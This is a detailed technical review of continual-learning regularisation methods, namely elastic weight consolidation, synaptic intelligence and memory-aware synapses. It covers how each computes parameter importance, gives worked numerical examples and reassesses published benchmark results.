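The last version, batched, adds up the gradients of 128 images and squares the total. Van de Ven suspects that it arose because PyTorch, a widely used software library, returns one combined gradient per batch, so code that needs separate gradients has to process images one at a time, which is slow. Squaring after adding changes the result. If two images have gradients of 0.3 and −0.3 for some parameter, squaring first gives an average of 0.09, while adding first gives zero, so a parameter that affects both images looks unimportant. The size of the result also depends on whether the code sums or averages the gradients within a batch, which changes it by a factor of 128², or about 16,000. The popular continual learning libraries Avalanche and PyCIL both use batched gradients, so this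 is probably the most common version in published results.

Van de Ven and Tolias add a sixth version. The EWC paper does not specify how the Fisher information was computed, but van de Ven and Tolias learned that the original code used the label to which the network gave the highest probability. For training images that the network classifies correctly, this gives the same value as the empirical Fisher.

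### One image at 99 per cent confidence

A logit is a network's raw score for a class, before the scores are converted to probabilities. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to a logit as p − y, where p is the predicted probability of that class and y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise. For example, if a network trained to tell 0s from 1s gives an image of a 0 the correct class with probability 0.99, the gradient for that class's logit is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

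For the logit of class 0, the gradient is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 if the label is 0, and 0.99 if the label is 1. The squares are 0.0001 and 0.9801. The exact Fisher weights them by the network's probabilities:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099

The empirical Fisher uses only the true label and gives 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller than the exact Fisher. The exact Fisher is correct here because it equals the actual curvature of the loss with respect to this logit, p(1 − p) = 0.0099. With only two classes, the factor of 99 applies to every parameter in the network, because the gradients for the two labels always differ by the same ratio.

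The sampled version gives 0.0001 when it draws the label 0, which happens 99 times in 100, and 0.9801 otherwise. Its average is right, but almost all of it comes from the rare draws. With 10,000 images like this one, about 100 draws would produce the unlikely label, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. With 100 images, there is a 37 per cent chance that no draw produces it.

The exact Fisher is p/(1 − p) times the empirical one, where p is the model's confidence on an image. Changing λ can therefore make up for the difference only if p is the same for every image. If p were always 0.99, for example, an empirical Fisher with λ = 9,900 would give the same penalty as an exact one with λ = 100.

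| Probability of the correct class | Exact Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 | 999 |

An image whose correct class gets probability 0.6 counts about 24 times as much as one at 0.99 in the exact Fisher, and 1,600 times as much in the empirical Fisher. The empirical version therefore mainly reflects the images the network found hard, and changing λ doesn't correct this. Liu and Chang regard the shrinking of importance as the network becomes confident as a basic flaw of EWC, and propose reversing the sign of the logits when computing importance.

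Mislabelled images make the problem worse. If the image of the 0 is labelled as a 1, its empirical Fisher is 0.9801, nearly 10,000 times that of the correctly labelled image, while its exact Fisher is still 0.0099. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* shows the effect in a small two-class network trained on 512 points. When 5 per cent of the points were mislabelled, they contributed 78 per cent of the empirical Fisher's total.

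### What the choice does to accuracy

Van de Ven tested the five versions on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small colour photographs into five two-class tasks. Both tests were task-incremental, with a separate head for each task. Split MNIST used a network with two hidden layers of 400 units, and Split CIFAR-10 used a reduced ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, without pre-training. Each version of EWC ran with a wide range of λ values and 30 random seeds. The table gives each version's average accuracy at its best λ, with the standard error of the mean in brackets, and its total training time in seconds.

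| Fisher computation | Split MNIST (%) | Time (s) | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 (0.16) | 121 | 84.91 (0.65) | 972 |
| Exact, 500 images | 98.93 (0.15) | 58 | 84.57 (0.72) | 668 |
| Sampled labels | 99.12 (0.12) | 101 | 83.77 (0.72) | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 (0.12) | 100 | 83.28 (0.77) | 817 |
| Batched | 99.11 (0.16) | 58 | 83.38 (0.66) | 667 |
| No EWC | 85.41 (0.88) | 53 | 69.53 (1.34) | 627 |

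On Split MNIST, every version reaches about 99 per cent, so the benchmark is too easy to separate them. On Split CIFAR-10, van de Ven calls the exact versions substantially better than the rest, which seems too strong. The exact version beats the batched one by 1.5 points, but if the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points, so the gap could be chance. Using EWC in any form adds about 14 points or more.

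On Split MNIST, EWC needs a λ orders of magnitude larger with the batched Fisher than with the exact Fisher to reach the same accuracy. Someone who takes the best λ for the exact Fisher and uses it in a library with the batched one would apply almost no penalty, and might conclude that EWC does not work. Similarly, several earlier papers reported poor results for EWC on multi-head Split MNIST, but van de Ven and Tolias obtained competitive ones after searching λ values several orders of magnitude above the usual range. Their explanation is that telling two digits apart is easy, so the gradients that remain after training are tiny, and so is the Fisher information. They also found that accuracy depended little on how they computed the Fisher information.

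Van de Ven makes three recommendations:

1. Papers that use EWC, or any other method based on the Fisher information, should describe how they computed it.
2. Researchers should not take the best λ from another paper, especially if they cannot be sure that the two implementations match.
3. It is preferable to compute the Fisher information exactly. If that is too slow, using fewer images seems better than approximating in some other way.

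The first two follow from the λ results. The third rests on the small gap on Split CIFAR-10, and the published version of van de Ven's post words the advice on fewer images more cautiously, as something that "might be better". Using fewer images does save time. Computing the exact Fisher on 500 images added about 41 seconds to training on Split CIFAR-10, about the same as the batched version, while the full exact version added 345 seconds. But both benchmarks have only two classes per task, the case where an exact calculation takes the least compute. With 100 classes, 500 images would need 50,000 gradients, and sampled labels might then be the better compromise.

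*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* later removed the difference in scale by rescaling every set of importances to an average of one, so that only the pattern across parameters could differ. Its experiments trained small add-on weights inside a pre-trained image model on ten tasks of 20 classes each, from a collection of artistic renditions of objects. Sampled labels gave 64.8 per cent and the empirical Fisher 64.2, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 1.4 points. This is a weak test, partly because both versions did best at the largest λ the experiment allowed, so both might have done better with a larger one. Each task's importances also came from only 128 images, too few for sampled labels to work well if the network was confident about most of them.

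It may even be possible to skip step 3. Many networks are trained with Adam, which already keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient. *Fishers for Free* replaces the Fisher information in EWC with this average and reports that it also clearly beats a uniform penalty. Since the average is computed from batch gradients, it resembles the batched version of the Fisher information, though its scale differs again. The best results came from multiplying it by the number of examples used to compute the original Fisher information. This rescaling adds no tuning work, since λ needs a search anyway.

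### The original experiments: permuted digits

EWC first attracted attention for its results on permuted MNIST, where it outperformed a uniform penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three permutations, one after another. With plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy on the first task dropped once training on the second began, and dropped further during the third.

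They then compared EWC with dropout on longer sequences. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and earlier work had used it to reduce forgetting but obtained reasonable results on at most two permutations. For dropout, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings, with networks up to 2,000 units wide, and stopped training early when the error on all the permutations seen so far began to rise. This early stopping uses held-out data from old tasks, which is normally not allowed in continual learning. Even so, dropout did not scale to longer sequences, while EWC's error grew only modestly as tasks accumulated.

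Van de Ven and Tolias later tested EWC on the domain-incremental form of this benchmark, where its accuracy averaged 94.3 per cent, against 78.5 for fine-tuning and 97.6 for joint training. This is one of the few settings in which EWC does well without the task label.

### Which weights the tasks share

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also asked whether EWC gives each task its own weights or lets tasks share them. To find out, they compared the Fisher information of two tasks layer by layer. They scaled each task's values in a layer to add up to one and computed an overlap score, which for diagonal values works out as

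overlap = Σ √(F_1,i · F_2,i)

The overlap score is 1 if both tasks rely on the same weights in the same proportions, and 0 if they rely on entirely different weights. If a layer had two weights, with importances of 0.9 and 0.1 for the first task and 0.1 and 0.9 for the second, the score would be 2 × √0.09 = 0.6.

This test used a deeper network, with six hidden layers of 100 units, and two kinds of task pair. When the tasks differed only in an 8 × 8 square of shuffled pixels at the centre of the image, the Fisher overlap stayed high in every layer. When the shuffled square was 26 × 26, most of the 28 × 28 image, the overlap was low in the early layers and higher near the output. Shuffling the pixels changes what the early layers have to detect, but the later layers can serve both tasks because both classify images as the same ten digits.

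In other sequences of tasks, the conflict occurs in those later layers. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained three kinds of image network on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. After the second task, responses to images had changed most in the layers nearest the output and stayed fairly stable in the early ones. Resetting the later layers to their old values restored much of the accuracy on the first task. When they trained with EWC, strengthening its penalty reduced forgetting mainly by keeping those later layers stable. This suggests that the Fisher information matters most in the layers near the output when the tasks use similar images, because early layers that detect edges and textures work for the new images as well as the old ones.

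### Ten Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' more ambitious test was in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. They trained a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which estimates the value of each possible action from the screen image, on ten Atari games, one at a time and in random order, with returns to earlier games. They drew ten sets of ten games from a pool of 19, each of which a DQN trained on that game alone could play at human level, and ran each set with four random seeds.

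The agent's score on each game ran from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total across the ten games was 10. Without EWC, the agent never learned to play more than one game and its total stayed below 1, whereas with EWC it learned several.

The agent also had a good deal of help beyond the penalty:

- Every layer had its own biases and gains for each game, two extra numbers per unit that shift and rescale its output. This is a small form of parameter isolation.
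- The agent kept a separate replay buffer for each game, a store of recent experience to learn from. The paper gives the size as 500,000 experiences in its text and 50,000 in its list of settings.
- A separate model recognised which game was on the screen and selected the matching biases, gains and buffer. Replacing it with the true task label improved the score only modestly.
- The network had about four times as many parameters as the standard DQN.

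The experiment therefore shows that EWC can work as part of such a system, but it is weaker evidence of what the penalty achieves alone. The setup also resembles task-incremental learning, because the agent always had a task label, even if the label was inferred. Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied the penalty for a game only after the agent had played 20 million frames of it, with λ = 400. They estimated the Fisher information from 100 batches of 32 experiences each.

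EWC did not match the scores of ten separate networks, each trained on one game. To see whether the importance estimates were at fault, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single game, added random noise to its weights, and measured how far its score fell. They used three kinds of noise. The first had the same size for every weight. The second was larger for weights with low Fisher information and smaller for those with high, imitating the changes that EWC permits. The third changed only weights that, according to the Fisher information, had no effect on the output.

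The agent tolerated the second kind of noise better than the first, whichever game it had learned, so the diagonal Fisher information identifies weights that matter. The third kind lowered the score as much as the second, although it should have done no harm, so some of the weights that EWC leaves entirely free also affect performance. One plausible reason is that a unit can be inactive for every example used to estimate the Fisher information. Its incoming weights then have a gradient of exactly zero, but a large enough change to them would switch the unit on.

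Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that their method is overconfident about which parameters are unimportant, and that this is probably its main limitation. They attribute this overconfidence to the Laplace approximation, which estimates a weight's importance from the loss at a single point. They suggest that Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over each weight during training, might give better estimates.

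## Synaptic intelligence: importance gathered during training

EWC computes its importances in a separate pass over the old task's images after training has ended. SI instead builds up its importances while the network trains, using the gradient of the loss and the change in each parameter, both of which training already produces at every step.

Zenke and colleagues developed SI partly because the exact Fisher information takes longer to compute with every extra class, although sampling the labels largely removes this problem. They also drew on neuroscience. An ordinary network stores one number per connection, whereas a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, has internal chemistry that helps to determine which changes last. SI gives each parameter an internal state, made up of its current value, its old value and a running estimate of its importance. Zenke and colleagues do not claim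 that biological synapses follow their rule.

### Sharing out the fall in loss

When training moves the parameters by a small step δ, the loss changes by approximately

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ Σ g_i δ_i

where g_i is the gradient of the loss for parameter i. Each term in the sum belongs to one parameter, so the formula divides the change in loss among them. Suppose one step lowers θ₁ by 0.1 where its gradient is 2, and raises θ₂ by 0.3 where its gradient is −0.1. The loss falls by about 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.23, and θ₁ earns most of the credit although it moved less.

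Adding up these terms over a whole task, in the limit of very small steps, gives a path integral:

L(start) − L(end) = Σ ω_i, where ω_i = −∫ g_i(θ(t)) θ′_i(t) dt

Here ω_i is parameter i's credit, its share of the total fall in loss during the task. The total depends only on where training starts and ends, but the shares also depend on the path between those points. Similarly, a walker going from one point on a hill to a lower one loses the same height by any path, but how much of it she loses walking north and how much walking east depends on the path.

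In practice, SI adds −g_i δ_i to a running sum at every step. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the update is δ_i = −ηg_i, so each step adds ηg_i², which is never negative. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, point out that the credit is then proportional to the sum of a parameter's squared updates. A synapse could compute this on its own, since it undergoes those updates.

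### From credit to importance

Credit alone would be a poor measure of stiffness, because a parameter can earn a lot of it by moving a long way down a gentle slope. Zenke and colleagues therefore replace the old loss with a quadratic that has its minimum where training ended, and that falls by the same amount ω_i over the same net distance Δ_i. Only one quadratic does this, and its coefficient is ω_i/Δ_i². With a small constant added to the denominator, the importance from one task is

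Ω_i = ω_i / (Δ_i² + ξ)

The damping ξ keeps the score finite for a parameter that ends the task almost where it started.

If a model has one parameter with the loss ½h(θ − θ*)², and training moves it a distance d to θ*, the loss falls by ½hd². SI attributes the whole decrease to that parameter and divides it by d², which gives an importance Ω of h/2 when ξ is zero. With c = 1, SI's penalty c Ω (θ − θ*)² then equals the old loss, ½h(θ − θ*)². For example, if h = 4 and d = 3, the loss falls by 18, the importance is 2, and the penalty is 2(θ − θ*)².

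Real training takes finite steps, which inflate the credit. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step in this example has a gradient of 12 and moves the parameter by 0.6. SI credits the parameter with 7.2, but the loss falls by only 6.48 because the slope flattens during the step. By the end of training the credit adds up to 20 instead of 18, the importance is 2.22, and c = 0.9 recovers the old loss. The gradients are computed on small batches of images, and their noise inflates the credit much further. Zenke and colleagues advise a c below 1 for this reason.

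Damping has the opposite effect, most strongly for parameters that moved little. If the same parameter had started only 0.1 from its optimum, its credit would be 0.02. The correct importance would still be 2, but SI would give 1.82 with ξ = 0.001 and 0.18 with ξ = 0.1.

### The algorithm

Before the first task, set every Ω_i to zero. Then, for each task:

1. Save the starting parameters and set every credit ω_i to zero.
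2. At each training step, compute the gradient g_i of the current task's loss alone, without the penalty.
3. Let the optimiser update the parameters using the full loss, penalty included, and record each parameter's change δ_i.
4. Add −g_i δ_i to ω_i.
5. When the task ends, compute the net distance Δ_i that each parameter moved, and replace any negative ω_i with zero.
6. Add ω_i / (Δ_i² + ξ) to Ω_i.
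7. Move the anchor to the current parameters.

The first task has no penalty because every Ω_i is still zero. Ehret, Henning and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks*, count four stored values per parameter during training: the importance, the anchor, the credit and a temporary copy of the parameter from before the current step.

The 2017 paper does not mention the clamp at zero in step 5, but Benzing could not reproduce the paper's results without the clamp. A parameter's credit turns negative when the penalty pulls it back towards its anchor more strongly than the new task's gradient pushes it away, so that it moves uphill on the new task's loss. Benzing found no negative credits at the end of the first task, which has no penalty, but many on later tasks.

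The original code seems to clamp the running total Ω_i instead of each task's contribution. Suppose a parameter has an importance of 2 from the first task, and the second task would contribute −1.5. Clamping each contribution leaves the importance at 2, while clamping the total lowers it to 0.5 and removes most of the parameter's protection. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) clamps each contribution for this reason.

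Implementations also differ on step 3. Ehret and colleagues compute the credit from the update that the optimiser would have made on the task loss alone. They saw no noticeable difference from using the full loss.

Synaptic intelligence resets the credits after each task but keeps the importances. Whether to reset anything else has to be settled by experiment. Zenke and colleagues reset Adam's running averages between tasks in most of their experiments, but got better results on permuted MNIST by keeping them. Benzing usually reinitialised the network's weights before each new task and found that this improved accuracy. With reinitialisation, the starting parameters differ from the anchor, so the program has to store both.

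### When the score measures curvature

The single parameter's importance was half its curvature. Zenke and colleagues examine how far this extends to many parameters by working out the credits for a quadratic loss under gradient descent with very small steps. If the Hessian is diagonal, meaning that the parameters do not interact, each one behaves like the single parameter above. Their formula for this case omits the factor of one half, although the general formula they derive it from includes that factor. The factor makes c = 1 the right strength.

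When parameters interact, the score from a single training run can be badly wrong. For example, the loss θ₁² + θ₁θ₂ + θ₂² is lowest at (0, 0), and both parameters have a curvature of 2, so both should get an importance of 1. If training starts at (1, 0), the interaction first pushes θ₂ down to about −0.19, and training then brings it back to 0. Its credit is 0.125, but its net movement is zero. With ξ = 0.001, the importance of θ₂ is 125, against 0.87 for θ₁. With ξ = 0.1, the two scores are 1.25 and 0.80, so the damping here changes the scores substantially as well as preventing a division by zero.

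Errors like this cancel on average. Zenke and colleagues show that over many random starting points, the average credit is proportional to the curvature, and dividing by the average squared distance removes the scale. But a network normally trains from one starting point, so this result only suggests that the scores will be roughly right across many parameters.

Zenke and colleagues also claim a match for a Hessian of rank one, where the loss curves in a single direction and is flat in all the others. This case matters to them because flat directions leave room for later tasks. The match holds for the credits, but the division in step 6 removes it. Consider the loss ½(3θ₁ + θ₂)² with training started at (3, 1). The curvatures are 9 and 1, and the credits are 45 and 5, in the same proportion. But the parameters move distances of 3 and 1, so dividing by the squared distances gives both an importance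 of 5. A large ξ would preserve the difference by making the two denominators nearly equal. Benzing found this effect on permuted MNIST with ξ = 0.1, where the denominator was almost equal to ξ for nearly every weight, so the importance was roughly ten times the credit.

The loss of a real network is not quadratic, and its curvature changes along the training path. Zenke and colleagues acknowledge that SI's score then has no simple relation to the curvature at the end of training, though they found the two correlated in their experiments. SI's score does have an advantage over the empirical Fisher, which shrinks to zero when the network fits its training data perfectly. Because SI sums over the whole path, its score includes the larger gradients from earlier in training and does not vanish.

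### The original experiments

Zenke and colleagues first tested SI on Split MNIST with a separate head for each pair of digits. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units and trained for ten epochs on each task, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 64, c = 1 and ξ = 0.001. After training on all five tasks, average accuracy over ten runs on the first two had fallen to chance without the penalty, but only slightly with SI.

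The second test used ten permuted MNIST tasks and a larger network, with two hidden layers of 2,000 units, trained for 20 passes over each task with batches of 256. A coarse search on held-out images gave c = 0.1, and ξ was also 0.1. SI kept accuracy high on all ten tasks, only slightly below a network trained on all of them together, and comparable to EWC. However, Zenke and colleagues copied the EWC curve from a figure in the EWC paper instead of running EWC themselves. Benzing later trained both methods on the same network with separately tuned strengths. Average accuracy was 97.2 per cent for SI and 97.1 per cent for EWC, which supports the original conclusion.

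On the permuted digits, SI also changed which weights the network used. In the first layer, the credits for different tasks were uncorrelated with or without the penalty, as expected, since each task shuffles the pixels differently. In the second layer, the credits became more correlated under fine-tuning as tasks accumulated, meaning that each new task changed weights that earlier tasks had relied on. With SI, they stayed largely uncorrelated, so the network learned new tasks mostly by changing other weights.

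The third experiment used colour photographs. A network with four convolutional layers and a separate head for each task learned all ten classes of CIFAR-10, then five tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes and a tenth as many images per class. It trained on each task for 60 passes through the data. Zenke and colleagues tried values of c from 0.001 to 0.1, repeated each run five times, and report results for c = 0.1. Without the penalty, accuracy was lower the older the task. With SI, accuracy was similar across all six tasks, and higher than without the penalty on every task except the last, which had no later training after it.

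They also trained a new network from scratch on each task alone. On the five small tasks, the SI network matched or beat these networks on held-out images, although its training accuracy was lower. They conclude that SI helps the network to generalise when a new task has little data. This comparison cannot show that the penalty was responsible, because the SI network had also learned useful features from the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. On the last task, SI did no better than the network without the penalty, which had also trained on CIFAR-10 first.

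A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence. The same kind of network learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five, with and without SI, ten times each. SI improved accuracy on the second task by about 4.5 points for values of c between 0.1 and 10. Here both networks had learned the first five classes, so the gain must come from the penalty, which may reduce overfitting by holding the old features in place.

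### What SI needs from the training run

SI can measure parameter importance only during training. A downloaded pretrained network comes with its final parameters but not its training path, so every importance starts at zero. During the first new task, SI therefore amounts to plain fine-tuning, and nothing protects what the network already learned. EWC can still estimate importance for such a network if a sample of the old inputs is available. MAS can too, and Aljundi and colleagues stress that it can use any set of inputs.

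Zhang and colleagues met this limit when teaching a pretrained language model 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence. They froze the model's weights and trained small matrices added to them (LoRA), with SI scoring only the entries of those matrices. Averaged over all combinations with their other methods, SI raised the share of answers the model still knew at the end by about 6 percentage points on two sets of natural-language questions, and had no detectable effect on random symbols. But under every method they tried, the model lost much of its general ability in mathematics and knowledge tests. SI could not have prevented this, because its importances were computed only from the new questions.

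Their best combinations also merged the added matrices into the main weights after each task and started again with new ones. SI's importances then applied to the new parameters in the same positions, so the penalty protected parameters whose role had changed. This seems to have hurt performance on the random symbols but not on the natural-language questions.

The score also depends on the optimiser, because the path taken during training determines how the credit is divided between parameters. On the loss θ₁² + θ₁θ₂ + θ₂², gradient descent from (1, 0) gives θ₁ a credit of 0.875 and θ₂ a credit of 0.125. An optimiser that went straight to (0, 0) would never move θ₂, so θ₁ would get all the credit. EWC would assign the same importances in both cases since, as Maltoni and Lomonaco note, it uses only the loss surface around the point where training converged. Benzing gives an extreme example,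 in which the optimiser divides each gradient by its own square. Every step then adds the same amount to every parameter's credit, so the credits no longer distinguish between parameters.

Ordinary training choices also affect the score. Benzing argues that a learning rate that falls during training gives more weight to early gradients, which are less informative about the final network. A task with fewer images also gets fewer updates for the same number of passes, so its total credit is smaller and SI may protect it too weakly. The practical effect is less clear. When Benzing replaced Adam with gradient descent with momentum on permuted MNIST, SI's accuracy was similar, although training occasionally diverged.

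Finally, SI must be told when a task ends. Zenke and Laborieux see this as a critical drawback of such methods, since experience outside a benchmark rarely comes divided into tasks. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tests a version of SI for a robot that learns without task boundaries. This version recomputes the importances after every update, divides by the sum of squared steps instead of the net distance, and makes old contributions decay very slowly. But without task boundaries, the anchor never moves from the network's initial parameters, so the penalty pulls the network away from anything it has learned.

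## Memory-aware synapses: importance from the sensitivity of the output

EWC and SI both derive importance from the loss, whereas MAS derives it from how much the network's output would change if a parameter moved slightly. Aljundi and colleagues prefer the output because it can be computed without correct labels. They also point out that training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the gradients are close to zero, but the output need not be at a minimum.

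### The score and its shortcut

Let F(x; θ) be the network's output for an input x. If every parameter moves by a small amount δ_i, the output changes by about Σ g_i(x) δ_i, where g_i(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to parameter i. MAS averages the size of this derivative over N inputs:

Ω_i = (1/N) Σ_x ‖g_i(x)‖

With a single output, the double bars mean the absolute value. A classifier has one output per class, so g_i(x) is a list of derivatives and the bars mean the square root of the sum of their squares. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) restates the score with an average over the outputs instead. Both versions need one backward pass per output for every input, because a backward pass computes the gradient of a single number with respect to all the parameters. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of classes, as it does for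 the exact Fisher information.

To save time, Aljundi and colleagues collapse the output into one number, the sum of its squares, and measure how sensitive that number is:

Ω_i = (1/N) Σ_x |∂‖F(x; θ)‖² / ∂θ_i|

Differentiating the squared norm of the output takes one backward pass per input, however many classes there are. The absolute value of each input's gradient has to be taken before averaging, because otherwise gradients of opposite sign cancel. Code that averages the squared norm over a batch and then differentiates has this fault, which also affects the batched Fisher information.

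The shortcut measures changes in the length of the output vector but not in its direction. Suppose an image gives two outputs of 1 each, and their derivatives with respect to a parameter are 1 and −1. Changing that parameter changes which class wins, but the gradient of the squared norm is 2(1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = 0. In practice, the effect on forgetting seems small. Aljundi and colleagues ran both versions three times on each of two pairs of tasks. Average forgetting on the first task was 0.51 points with the full list of derivatives and 0.50 with the shortcut.

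### A linear unit, and Hebb's rule

A single unit with weights (2, 1) and no other parameters has the output y = 2x₁ + x₂. The output is 2 for the input (1, 0) and 3 for the input (1, 1). The derivative of y² with respect to a weight is 2y times the input on that weight.

| Input | Output y | Gradient of y² for weight 1 | Gradient of y² for weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 6 | 6 |
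| Importance (average) | | 5 | 3 |

We can check the first weight's score by raising that weight by 0.01. The squared outputs rise from 4 to 4.0401 and from 9 to 9.0601, an average increase of 0.0501, which is about 0.01 times the score of 5. The second weight scores lower because it has no effect on the output for the first input.

Each entry in the table is twice the input times the output. Aljundi and colleagues connect this to Donald Hebb's 1949 theory of learning in the brain, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons at its two ends are active at the same time. The parallel is loose, because in MAS the product of the two activities determines how strongly the penalty resists changes to a weight but does not change the weight itself.

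The same product appears in a deep network if we treat each layer separately, a variant that Aljundi and colleagues call local MAS. It differentiates the squared norm of one layer's outputs with respect to that layer's weights only. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive sum and output zero otherwise. The weight from unit i to unit j affects only the output of unit j. If unit j is active, the derivative is 2y_i y_j, as in the linear unit. If it is inactive, y_j is zero, so the derivative and the product are both zero. Local MAS can therefore compute importances from the activations, without a backward pass.

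However, local MAS does not account for what the later layers do with a unit's output. Suppose the linear unit above feeds the network's only output through a weight of 0.1. The global version squares that weight, so the importances fall a hundredfold, to 0.05 and 0.03, while local MAS still gives 5 and 3.

### Importance without labels

Since neither version uses labels, MAS can compute importance after training has ended, including for a downloaded network, and on whatever inputs the network receives in use. Aljundi and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera. A mounted camera records from one angle and in one kind of light, so its network no longer needs to handle others. Computing importance on the camera's images protects the parameters the network uses for them and leaves other parameters free to learn later tasks.

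EWC can also compute importance from unlabelled data if it uses the exact or sampled Fisher information, which takes its labels from the network's own predictions. Aljundi and colleagues list this as something EWC cannot do, but that is true only of the empirical Fisher. SI cannot use unlabelled data, because its scores come from the training run. The advantage of MAS over EWC is therefore smaller than the 2018 paper suggests, at least for classifiers. MAS is easier to apply to networks that do not output probabilities, since the Fisher information requires a probability distribution over possible answers.

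### Logits or probabilities

The definition of MAS doesn't specify whether a classifier's output means the logits or the probabilities computed from them, and the two give very different importance scores. Benzing reads the paper's text as meaning the probabilities, but notes that the published code seems to use the logits.

A network with two classes might output equal and opposite logits, such as 2.3 and −2.3, which give the first class a probability of 0.99. The table shows the gradient of the squared norm with respect to the first logit. Every parameter's score depends on gradients like this one.

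| Probability of the first class | Score from probabilities | Score from logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.096 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.144 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.019 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 6.91 |

The probability-based score falls to nearly zero once the network is confident, as the Fisher information does, because a probability close to 1 barely changes with its logit. The logit-based score keeps growing. The argument that MAS avoids vanishing gradients therefore holds only for logits.

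Logits also have a drawback. Adding 10 to both logits changes no prediction, but when the first class has probability 0.99, it raises the first logit's score from 4.6 to 24.6 and the second's from 4.6 to 15.4. Benzing calls this dependence on a shared shift potentially undesirable. Liu and Chang object that large negative logits also receive high importance, although they hardly affect the probabilities.

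These differences had no visible effect on accuracy when Benzing tuned the penalty strength separately for each version. Accuracy on permuted MNIST was 97.2 per cent with logits and 97.3 per cent with probabilities. On the sequence of CIFAR-10 and five CIFAR-100 tasks, it was 73.9 and 73.7 per cent. But the best strengths were 0.001 for logits and 500 for probabilities on permuted MNIST, and 0.1 and 200 on the CIFAR tasks. As with the versions of the Fisher information, a strength tuned for one does not carry over to the other.

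### Two tasks on a pretrained network

Aljundi and colleagues first tested MAS on pairs of image-classification tasks, using a multi-head network whose shared layers came from AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet. The tasks were to classify indoor scenes, bird species and flower species, with 2,040 to 5,994 images per task. ImageNet did not count as a task, because SI would have required training on it from scratch to score the weights.

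The table shows how many points of accuracy each method lost on the first task after learning the second. The last two columns show the paper's accuracies averaged over the four pairs of tasks.

| Method | Birds → scenes | Scenes → birds | Flowers → birds | Flowers → scenes | Accuracy on new task (%) | Accuracy on both tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 8.0 | 9.3 | 13.2 | 7.9 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
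| EWC | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 53.4 | 59.7 |
| SI | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| MAS | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 53.1 | 59.7 |

MAS forgot the least in three of the four pairs. It also learned the new tasks slightly less well than EWC and SI, so the three finished within 0.2 points of each other on average accuracy. Its lower forgetting looks more like the result of a different balance between old and new tasks than of a better importance score.

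That balance depends on the penalty strength. Aljundi and colleagues kept λ = 1 for MAS in all the image-classification experiments but had to vary it for EWC and SI. They chose the largest value that still allowed acceptable performance on the new task. Aljundi (2019) adds in the doctoral thesis *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* that the smallest λ that keeps forgetting acceptably low might strike a better balance, but finding it would require the old data. On five permuted MNIST tasks, the results changed little for λ around 1. Still, 1 is not a universal setting, since Benzing's best values for the logit version were much smaller and Aljundi and colleagues used 5 in a later experiment.

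They also used the pairs to check whether MAS needs the training images. They computed importance on the training images, on the test images without their labels, and on both. Forgetting was between 0.2 and 1.7 points in every case. In the thesis, Aljundi plots the thousand most important parameters and finds that their scores are nearly the same on training and test images. This is expected, since both sets come from the same collection, but it confirms that the labels add nothing.

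Local MAS was faster but less accurate, with average forgetting of about 3 points against 1 for the global version. The local version forgot more than EWC or SI on the same pairs and about as much as LwF, which penalises changes in the outputs.

### Eight datasets in a row

A longer test used eight tasks: flowers, scenes, birds, cars, aircraft, human actions, letters in photographs, and house numbers. MAS lost an average of only 0.49 points per task between learning it and finishing the sequence. Final accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

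| Method | Mean of first seven tasks | House numbers (last task) | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 25.1 | 90.3 | 33.2 |
| LwF | 43.9 | 88.9 | 49.5 |
| SI | 48.3 | 66.1 | 50.5 |
| MAS | 50.3 | 69.1 | 52.7 |

MAS beat SI on all eight tasks, by about 2 points overall. But by the eighth task, house numbers, the penalties had made both networks less able to learn new tasks. MAS reached 69 per cent on it, 21 points below fine-tuning, a shortfall that its forgetting figure of 0.49 does not measure. LwF learned the house numbers almost as well as fine-tuning did, but forgot more of the earlier tasks.

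Aljundi's thesis describes the MAS results as the state of the art in 2018, when the method was new. De Lange and colleagues later compared MAS with more methods on the same eight datasets.

### Choosing what to protect

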